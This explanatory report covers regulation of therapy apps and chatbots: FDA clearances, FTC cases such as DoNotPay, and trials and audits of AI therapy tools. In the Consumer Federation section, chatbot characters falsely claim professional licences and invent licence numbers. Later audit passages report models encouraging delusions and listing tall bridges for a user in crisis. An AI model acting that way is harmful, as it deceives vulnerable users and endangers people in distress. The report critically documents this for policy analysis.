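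The new category set requirements for later devices of the same type. A maker must provide clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate the therapy as the software delivers it. The software documents must show that the program carries out that therapy effectively. The label must include warnings that the device is not a stand-alone therapy and does not replace medication. These requirements are manageable for a fixed set of lessons that a reviewer can read from beginning to end, but much harder to meet for a chatbot that composes a new reply each time.

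Pear based reSET-O, an app for people with opioid use disorder who take the medication buprenorphine, on reSET. The FDA (2018) cleared it through the 510(k) route about a year after receiving the application. Its authorised purpose was to keep patients in treatment. According to its entry in AccessGUDID, the federal device database, reSET-O "has not been shown to decrease illicit drug use or improve abstinence". A buyer who heard only that the FDA had cleared an app for opioid addiction would probably assume that it reduced drug use.

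Two insomnia apps followed by the same route, Pear's Somryst in 2020 and Big Health's Sleepio in 2024.

### Rejoyn

Rejoyn is the closest of these products to a depression chatbot. The FDA (2024) cleared it in March 2024 with reSET as its predicate. Otsuka, a drug company, sells it on prescription for adults aged 22 and over who have major depression and already take an antidepressant. Over six weeks, patients complete 18 memory exercises, in which they recall the expressions on a series of faces, and 18 short lessons based on CBT. They also receive text messages. The app doesn't monitor symptoms and cannot alert the prescriber.

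The Mirai trial randomly assigned 386 adults to Rejoyn or to a sham app, and everyone stayed on their medication. The sham app had a similar memory game with shapes instead of faces, and no therapy lessons. This controlled for the attention and encouragement that come with using any app, which the reSET trial had not done. The main outcome was the change in score on a 0-to-60 depression scale, on which participants started at about 28.

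The planned main analysis covered the 354 people who had completed at least one session and one follow-up assessment. Scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and by 7.25 with the sham, a difference of 1.78 points. The p-value was 0.0568, above the preset limit of 0.049, so the trial narrowly missed its main goal. When the analysis included everyone randomised, with missing scores estimated statistically, the difference was 2.12 points and the p-value was 0.0211. Four weeks after treatment ended, the difference among the 354 people had shrunk to about one point.

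Most of the improvement among Rejoyn users also occurred in the sham group. A seller who advertised only the nine-point fall would make the app's effect look about five times as large as it appears in the comparison with the sham.

In *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*, Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues (2026) examined how many patients improved by an amount they would notice. Several of them work for Otsuka or for Click Therapeutics, a digital therapeutics company. With a threshold of 10 points, 44.7% of Rejoyn users improved, against 35.4% of the sham group; with a threshold of 8 points, the figures were 50.3% and 44.9%. The team chose these thresholds after the trial, and the confidence intervals for both comparisons include no difference.

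The FDA nevertheless judged the data good enough for clearance. That decision is defensible for a low-risk addition to medication, especially as patients' own ratings of their depression also favoured Rejoyn. But clearing a product is not the same as finding it "clinically proven", and the agency told Otsuka that its decision did not establish compliance with laws that other agencies administer. An advertiser who called a result like this proof would have to explain why the planned main analysis missed its target.

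### Woebot

Woebot Health launched its chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and later offered it as an app that needed no prescription. In 2021 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to WB001, the company's product for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). WB001 never received marketing authorisation.

The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* includes a disclaimer that the company's other products, versions for adults, adolescents and maternal health, are "not evaluated, cleared, or approved by the FDA". It also claims that users form a bond with the chatbot comparable to the one between patients and human therapists. The disclaimer is accurate about the products' legal status, but it doesn't determine their intended use. A regulator could treat the comparison with therapists as evidence that the company meant the chatbot to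 do a therapist's work.

Woebot Health closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. These had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Adding it was harder still because the FDA had given no guidance on testing and validating products based on large language models. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices in general in November 2024 but did not discuss mental health devices until November 2025. Darcy also argued, in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

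This is a founder's account of her own company's decision, and other commercial pressures may have contributed. Authorisation had not guaranteed a viable business, as Pear's bankruptcy in 2023 showed. But Rejoyn's timeline supports her complaint. Its trial received funding in September 2020, and the FDA cleared it three and a half years later. A company that spent that long testing a chatbot built on one language model would probably want to replace the model before testing ended. The FDA can require a new submission when a maker changes a cleared device's software.

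The FDA had not ordered Woebot off the market. Darcy kept a team of nine working on a new product, and this time they planned to avoid the FDA. Dropping treatment claims can be cheaper for a small company than proving them.

### The example app and the device line

"Helps you feel calmer" is a wellness claim. It closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device, which plays music to "soothe and relax" people. "Clinically proven to reduce depression" is clearly a medical device claim, because the FDA cleared Rejoyn to reduce the symptoms of depression. Better evidence would help the company obtain an authorisation, but it would not turn this into a wellness claim.

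The claim "Eases anxiety with CBT techniques" is a close case, but it would probably make an app a device. "Eases" means much the same as "mitigates", and CBT is a recognised treatment for anxiety disorders. The company could argue that it meant everyday worry. Changing "anxiety" to "stress" would fit the claim to the FDA's list of wellness subjects and could take the product out of device regulation. Adding "disorder" after "anxiety" would make it clearly a device claim. The software might be identical in all three versions. However, changing the wording to "stress" would not settle the matter if the app screened users for panic disorder and guided them through treatment, since the FDA can take design into account.

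"Your AI therapist" doesn't name a condition, so it is weaker evidence that the product is a device than the depression claim is. But therapists treat disorders as well as everyday unhappiness, and the FDA would also look at what else the company said and what the chatbot did. If the phrase appeared beside a list of conditions such as depression and PTSD, the product would probably count as a device.

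The chatbot's statement "I am a licensed psychologist" is the hardest to classify. The rule on intended use covers statements by the company or its representatives, and it is unclear whether a reply generated by a model counts as a statement by either. The sentence also claims a qualification rather than stating what the app is for. If the chatbot went on to diagnose the user with depression, and the company knew from its logs that this happened regularly but left it running, the FDA would have a much better argument that diagnosis had become one of the app's intended uses.

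## The FTC and AI chatbots, 2024 to 2026

While the FDA was clearing apps with fixed lessons, the FTC began bringing cases over products built on generative AI. On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, five cases against companies it accused of using AI to deceive people or of misleading them about what their AI could do. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

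Three of the five cases concerned schemes that promised easy income from online shops supposedly run with AI. One of these schemes, Ascend Ecom, allegedly defrauded customers of at least $25 million. The fourth case was against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate product reviews, and the fifth was against DoNotPay. None of the cases involved mental health, but DoNotPay's is the closest FTC precedent for an "AI therapist" because the company had sold a chatbot as a substitute for a licensed professional.

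### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which it said could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website displayed a quotation calling the robot lawyer's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers and credited it to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young writers.

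The FTC described how the product actually worked in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot asked for any other questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings whatever the person typed. The service finally produced a half-page letter demanding money. It ran on a language-processing model, chat software and a connection to ChatGPT, and according to the FTC, nobody had trained any of these on a comprehensive and current body of American law.

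The most important allegation is that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. The FTC said that employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had not hired lawyers to do so. It therefore charged that the comparison to a lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. An advertiser must have evidence before it makes a claim, so the FTC could rely on the lack of testing and did not have to prove that the documents were worse than a lawyer's. A second count covered claims that the FTC called simply false, such as a promise to check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

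The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, had also been investigating DoNotPay for practising law without a licence. In January 2022 the company's chief executive promised the Bar to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. In June 2023, after the Bar sent a formal demand to stop, DoNotPay replied that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC still found it in the company's app-store listings that November.

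DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* lasts 20 years. It prohibits the company from claiming that an online product performs a professional service like a professional in the field unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, which the order defines much as the FTC does for health claims.

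The order's definition of professional services expressly includes psychological ones, so the order would apply if DoNotPay launched an AI therapist. Each violation could bring a civil penalty, with a maximum of $53,088 in 2025. The order binds only DoNotPay, and no court has tested the reasoning behind it. But the FTC could make the same argument about the example app's fourth statement, "Your AI therapist." It could argue that the phrase implies the product does what a therapist does, so the company needs evidence that it does.

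The company could answer that DoNotPay went much further than a label in its ads, comparing its product with human lawyers and telling people to rely on its expertise. That difference makes a case based only on the phrase "AI therapist" harder to win. But if the FTC established that the phrase promised a therapist's results, it would probably demand more evidence than it did from DoNotPay, because health claims need scientific evidence.

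Some commenters thought the DoNotPay settlement was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted the company to warn users about possible errors and collect less data, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits of the system. The FTC declined to make these changes in letters published as *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), because the order already dealt with the deception. DoNotPay could keep selling an untested chatbot as long as it described the chatbot honestly. A similar order against the maker of a therapy chatbot would remove the words "AI therapist" from the advertising, but people could still download the app and talk to it about their depression.

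### Workado and numerical claims

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. According to the agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), accuracy was lower because the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

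Makers of therapy apps can easily repeat this mistake. A company might test its chatbot on university students with mild anxiety, find that 85% of them improve, and advertise that figure. The figure would be accurate for the students, but readers with severe depression could learn very little from it about whether the chatbot would help them.

Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that Workado's product "did no better than a coin toss". This may be a little unfair, because the 53% in the FTC's analysis is the share of non-academic, AI-written text that the model classified correctly, and the analysis includes no figure for human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and never flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss. The same problem affects apps that claim to detect a disorder. If 10% of an app's users have depression,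 an app that classified every user as not depressed would be right 90% of the time.

Workado's order required no payment. The company must have evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and it must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. DoNotPay's order covers quality and quantity but not timeliness. Timeliness could matter a great deal for a chatbot whose underlying model has changed since its trial. The posting requirement would also be useful for a claim like "clinically proven to reduce depression", since readers could see whether the proof was one small trial of an older version. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC approved the final Workado order on 28 August 2025.

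### Requests for action on therapy chatbots

By early 2025 several organisations were asking the FTC to apply this law to mental health. The American Psychological Association wrote to the agency asking it to investigate companies whose chatbots present themselves as therapists. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint accusing the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, of marketing it deceptively to vulnerable people with unsupported claims about its health benefits, and of encouraging users to depend on it emotionally. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC has no duty to act on it.

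In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups sent the most detailed request, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. It concerned Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which let users create a character by supplying a name, a short description and a greeting. Each company's language model then writes the character's replies.

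The most popular therapy character on Character.AI, "Therapist", had the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" and 46 million interactions. The site had around sixty therapy characters besides the three the complaint named. On Meta's platform, the leading therapy characters had 2 million and 1.3 million interactions. These numbers don't show how many people used the characters. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* describes the 46 million as messages exchanged, and one user can send thousands.

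The Consumer Federation tested the most popular therapy character on each platform, along with one it had created. It also quoted a 404 Media journalist's conversation with a character on Meta's platform.

| Character | Platform | Claim in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "therapyy" | Meta | Licences in Washington DC, New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions |
| Therapist character that 404 Media tested | Meta | Licensed psychologist, licence number LP94372 |
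| "Therapist" | Character.AI | Licensed counsellor, but professional ethics forbid giving the number |
| "Trauma therapist", made by the Consumer Federation | Character.AI | Licensed in North Carolina, number 5255 |

The tester lived in or had recently been to each of the first three places on the "therapyy" list. The chatbot also offered a "secure link" to verify its licences, but the linked page did not exist.

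The "Trauma therapist" character that the Consumer Federation created is the most useful of these tests for deciding who is responsible. The Federation specified in the character's description that it was unlicensed, but the model still generated a claim that it was licensed. This weakens the argument Character.AI and Meta can make that users write the characters and are therefore responsible for any lies. However, the test was only one conversation, and the tester prompted the claim by writing that they were glad to see the character was a licensed therapist. Repeating the conversation many times with a neutral question would have been a stronger test, though a real user who believed the label might well write what the tester wrote.

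The characters also promised confidentiality, although both services' policies let the companies use what people typed for purposes such as product development or marketing. As with BetterHelp, this would probably be the easier part to prove, since the FTC would only have to compare the promise with what happens to the data.

### The section 6(b) study

The FTC's main response so far has been a study. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports about their business without first accusing them of anything. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion chatbots might affect children's mental health.

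In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The companies had 45 days to answer, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The FTC asked how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks. The formal resolution behind the orders also covers advertising and data handling.

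Orders like these let the agency obtain internal documents that an outside group like the Consumer Federation cannot see, such as a company's own tests of how often its characters claim to have a licence. The agency can publish what it learns, usually in a form that protects trade secrets, and can open an investigation if the answers suggest that a company broke the law. Commissioner Mark Meador said, in remarks reported by the website techyes, that if the facts showed a violation the FTC "should not hesitate to act". But the agency cannot use the study itself to establish that anyone broke the law, impose a penalty or make a company change its product.

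The study is also poorly suited to examining therapeutic claims. It is mainly about children, and the seven companies include neither a specialist maker of therapy chatbots nor Replika's maker.

No report from the study had been found by early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the orders. That delay is not unusual, since the FTC sent 6(b) orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report on them in September 2024. At that pace, the report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, after the companies have replaced the products they described to the FTC.

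### The change of policy since 2025

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who had voted for the DoNotPay case, became chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the first, its order against Rytr, on 22 December 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

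Rytr's customers could generate detailed product reviews from very little input. The 2024 Commission treated this as supplying the means of deception and voted 3–2 for the case, with Ferguson and Holyoak against. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new Commission concluded that the original complaint did not describe a violation. A company that supplies a tool can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in Rytr's case, and the 2024 complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners also rejected the unfairness claim, for lack of evidence that the service was likely to injure consumers or that any harm outweighed its benefits.

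Character.AI or Meta could try to use this reasoning, since a platform for making characters has plenty of harmless uses and users write the therapist characters. But a review from Rytr could mislead a shopper only after a customer had published it, whereas the company's own model makes a therapist character's false claim directly to the person it misleads. The FTC could therefore accuse the company itself of deceiving consumers. Both companies would also struggle to claim ignorance after the complaint of June 2025. An unfairness case would be harder, because after Rytr the agency would want evidence of likely injury and some account of the chatbots' benefits.

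The Rytr decision doesn't help a company that exaggerates what its own AI can do. The commissioners wrote that the FTC would continue to hold such companies accountable, and cited DoNotPay as an example. The Workado case began under Ferguson, and in *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) the law firm Benesch told its clients to expect more such cases. A company that advertises its product as "clinically proven to reduce depression" takes as much risk as it did in 2024.

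In 2026 the FTC also relaxed its position on health data by rescinding a policy requiring health apps and smart devices to warn users about breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. Despite the word "Rule" in the headline, Law360's summary describes a policy. Such a policy usually explains how the agency interprets a rule, so withdrawing it doesn't repeal the rule itself. The withdrawal also doesn't permit companies to lie about privacy.

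Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in April that only Ferguson and Meador remained on the five-member Commission to decide such cases, after President Trump fired its two Democrats and Holyoak left for another federal post. The administration also wants the FTC to help displace state AI laws.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that the FTC opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 into possible unfair or deceptive practices by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency had sent subpoenas to both companies by mid-October. The first reports did not specify what conduct the agency was examining, and the coverage does not connect the investigation to therapy.

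A July 2026 proposal might prove more relevant. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the proposal, a draft policy statement on AI systems that answer questions. If the FTC decides that a company can deceive consumers through its chatbot's politically slanted answers, it will be hard to explain why a chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychologist should be treated differently.

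### No therapy case so far

By early December 2026, the FTC had brought no publicly known case over a claim that an AI chatbot provides therapy or treats a mental disorder. Its leaders disagree less about the underlying principle than the lack of cases might suggest.

Ferguson made the argument for restraint when he voted for the DoNotPay settlement. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he wrote that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate "AI standing alone", and that the agency does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that the public would gain from strict enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a company whose system gave accurate advice, or whose advertising honestly described something less. The argument is at least as strong for therapy, since many people who talk to a chatbot about their depression cannot afford a therapist.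 According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she and Khan, who were on opposite sides over Rytr, both hoped AI would make many services cheaper.

Other critics worry about overreach. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children in 1978, and that Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for narrow safeguards against documented harms, so that children don't lose access to useful tools.

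These are good arguments against banning chatbots or restricting what they may discuss. They don't apply to a chatbot that invents a licence number, and Ferguson himself wrote that companies exploiting the hype around AI "should expect a knock on the door". Holyoak and Khan argued that honest firms can compete only if the FTC removes deception from the market. In mental health, a company that spends three years on a clinical trial has to compete with one that writes "clinically proven" in its app-store listing without having run one.

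The agency might also hesitate for practical reasons. The easiest claims to disprove are the ones chatbots make in conversation, but the FTC would have to persuade a judge that these are the company's own statements. After the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital*, a first case would probably bring in little money unless the company agreed to pay. The evidence also goes out of date. By the time the Consumer Federation filed its complaint, Meta had already given its characters a scripted reply saying they were not licensed, as 404 Media reported.

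A case about confidentiality would avoid some of these difficulties. The Consumer Federation gave the same material to every state attorney general, and some of them have been quicker to sue than the FTC.

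## What trials and audits show about the claims, 2025 to 2026

If the FTC or a state challenged an ad for a therapy chatbot, the company would have to produce the evidence it held when the ad ran. Dartmouth College published what it calls the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot in March 2025, and by November 2026 a meta-analysis had pooled 20 randomised trials. Several trials found that users' depression or anxiety improved. But many compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list, and in the best-known trials staff monitored for trouble, so a seller can truthfully make only much weaker claims than "clinically proven".

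### The Therabot trial

The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson have been developing Therabot at Dartmouth since 2019, using example dialogues between therapists and patients based on CBT. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Users spent about six hours with it on average.

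Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. In the eating disorder group, concerns about weight and body image fell 19%. These figures compare users only with their own starting points, and the announcement doesn't report how much depression or anxiety improved in the waiting-list group.

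An effect size is more informative because it divides the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper on another chatbot study called MHAI, reports effect sizes between 0.627 and 0.903 for Therabot. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.9 means the average Therabot user did better than about 82% of the waiting list.

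That is a big effect, but people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, while Therabot users expected help and were prompted every day to report how they felt. The trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effects of expectation and attention. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, a comparison group that receives some other plausible form of help. Jacobson nevertheless compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". A company that put this comparison in an ad would be making a claim the trial didn't test, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to a therapist.

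Staff also supervised the trial closely. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff corrected about one reply per 2,000 messages. At the same rate per user, an app with 100,000 users would produce about 12,000 replies that needed correcting and about 14,000 safety concerns that required staff to step in. A company that sells a similar chatbot without such a team is selling a product the trial didn't evaluate. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health.

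### Kai and Mindsurf

Two larger trials tested commercial products. The first, in Israel, tested Kai, a chatbot that combines CBT with several other therapies. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), seems to describe the same trial, but with 977 students, and gives the average scores below. Depression is scored from 0 to 27 and anxiety from 0 to 21, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

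| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression at the start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| Anxiety at the start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |

Kai's advantage over the waiting list on depression was 1.91 points. Only about half of that came from Kai users getting better, and the rest came from students on the waiting list getting worse. An advertiser could fairly say that Kai users ended up better off than students who got nothing, but "reduces depression by two points" would be wrong, since the average user improved by less than one point.

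Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, by about two points. But students' anxiety rose as much in group therapy as on the waiting list, so this particular therapy didn't help with anxiety, and the result doesn't show that Kai would do better than a treatment that works. On depression, the difference between Kai and group therapy was too small to meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Neither treatment did better than the waiting list on PTSD symptoms.

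The average student had only mild symptoms, but about 34% met the cutoff for likely clinical depression. Among those students, 46.5% of Kai users dropped below the cutoff, compared with 14.1% of those on the waiting list. Three months later the figures were 50.9% and 37.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a third of all participants had stopped answering by then.

Software also flagged signs of acute distress in Kai's users for licensed clinicians to review, and EurekAlert!, a site that carries university press releases, describes a human support team available around the clock. According to the medical news site HCPLive, Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. Her role there is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. Psych News Alert's *Conversational AI May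 Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the researchers as saying that Kai is best as "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

The other trial comes closer to the conditions in which people buy an app. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress. They gave a random half free access to the premium version of Mindsurf, a commercial app with a chatbot trained in CBT techniques, and gave the other half access six months later. In that time, the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, and the share of women with severe symptoms fell by up to 27%. The three economists declare no financial ties to the company.

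The trial supports marketing claims about Mindsurf as a whole but not about its chatbot alone, because the app also includes a mood diary and recorded exercises. About 82% of the women used the app in the first week and fewer than 10% were still active at six months, but the benefit lasted. When the researchers extended some women's access from three months to six, use rose by 39% but mental health didn't improve any further. A company that cited this trial to sell annual subscriptions would mostly be charging for months with no demonstrated added benefit.

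Mindsurf's maker limits the chatbot to mental health topics, has professionals review a sample of conversations and uses a separate AI system to look for acute distress. A company can do all of this at scale, unlike the close supervision researchers gave Therabot. A seller with the same safeguards could more safely rely on the trial than one without them.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

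The weakest design has no comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, which looks even better than Therabot's result. But this figure measures only the change since the start, and people often sign up for an app when they feel at their worst. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* notes that 36.4% of users were taking psychiatric medication and 23.9% were seeing a therapist. Even so, 57.2% of participants were in the group that didn't respond. A company could use this study to claim that users' scores fell on average, but not that the chatbot caused the drop.

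A waiting-list control accounts for natural recovery but not for expectation or attention. To claim that a chatbot's therapeutic design matters, a seller needs to compare it with something else that people might talk to or use. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in 185 adults, with one group using a generative chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, another using ordinary ChatGPT, and a third only filling in questionnaires. The therapy chatbot's results for depression and anxiety looked somewhat better, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The trial was a small pilot that could easily have missed a modest advantage, but it doesn't give a company charging for a specialised chatbot evidence that such a product works better than ChatGPT.

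*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a US trial with 400 people from racial or ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half got a generative chatbot for maternal health, and half got a children's book every month. After 12 months, the groups' average depression scores differed by 0.23 points and their anxiety scores by 0.10, differences that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot wasn't a therapy product, so the trial is weak evidence about therapy chatbots, but it does suggest that access to a helpful, knowledgeable chatbot isn't enough to improve mental health.

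Wysa had a similar result in a small London trial. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes 76 patients who were waiting for National Health Service treatment. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The researchers lost touch with 30 of the 76, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit, but a company could make its product look effective by reporting only the first number.

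Reviews that pool many trials find modest effects on depression and an unclear effect on anxiety. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes the most relevant one, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The meta-analysis found an effect size of 0.21 on depression (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), which would put the average user ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. With a more cautious method, which allows for more uncertainty when trials disagree, the interval included zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

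Two other reviews are a bit more favourable. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, pooled ten studies and found an effect of 0.40 on depression but again no significant effect on anxiety. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, found effects of about 0.4 on both depression and anxiety when the comparison group got little or nothing. The review's two trials against other conversational programs showed no reliable advantage, and the interval for depression was so wide that the chatbot could have been much better or much worse.

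Companies can also measure something easier than depression, such as the sentiment of what users type. In a study of 45 students, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment focused on managing emotions. The sentiment of users' messages became more positive than it did with a general-purpose chatbot, with an effect size of 0.99. The researchers state that their findings don't establish clinical efficacy. A marketing department might be tempted to advertise this result as "large improvements in mood", but software that scores the tone of a text doesn't measure anyone's illness.

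### When the product changes after the trial

Most advertised health products stay roughly the same after testing, but a chatbot company can replace the underlying language model overnight, and the new model may respond differently to the same user. A trial done before the change supports claims about the earlier version, which is no longer sold.

Researchers often don't report which version of a model they tested. The MHAI paper cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which used closed-source models without giving enough information to identify the version. A seller who cited such a study couldn't show that its current product was the one tested.

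*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in October 2023 in which Woebot Health randomly gave 160 people either its scripted chatbot or the same chatbot with generative features. Because everything else was the same, any difference between the groups would come from the new features or from chance.

But a trial of that size can reliably detect only large differences. With 80 people in each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is twice the effect on depression in the meta-analysis of generative AI. To have the same chance of showing that a new version is at most 0.1 standard deviations worse than the old one, a company would need about 1,570 people in each group. That would be expensive for a university but fairly easy for a popular app, which could give the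 new version to a random share of its users and send everyone the same questionnaire.

A company that has changed models since its trial could say so in the ad and let readers decide how much weight to give the old result. The new model may be better, but higher scores on general tests would not justify presenting the old trial as proof of how well the new model works.

### Safety audits

Trials with a few hundred people can easily miss rare but dangerous replies. Auditors look for these replies by messaging the chatbot as invented users in distress. This is much faster than a trial, and nobody gets hurt if the chatbot answers badly.

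The best-known audit is the Stanford-led study *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). The researchers identified what a good therapeutic relationship involves and tested whether models such as GPT-4o could provide it. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded badly to some critical symptoms. For instance, they encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attribute to the models' tendency to agree with users. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

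The researchers concluded that language models should not replace therapists, partly because they think the bond between therapist and patient requires human characteristics, such as having something at stake. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. This shows that people can feel such a bond with software, but not that the software can do what the bond is supposed to make possible, such as telling a patient something unwelcome.

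Moen (2026) reports in *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* that GPT-4o, in one published test, listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost a job. He also reports that none of 29 mental health chatbots in another test met the full standard for responding to a crisis. His page is on the website of a company that sells its own app, so he has some stake in other chatbots' failures.

In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an audit of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people seek support from the companies' chatbots. Newer models responded significantly better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such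 as requests for stories or roleplay about suicide.

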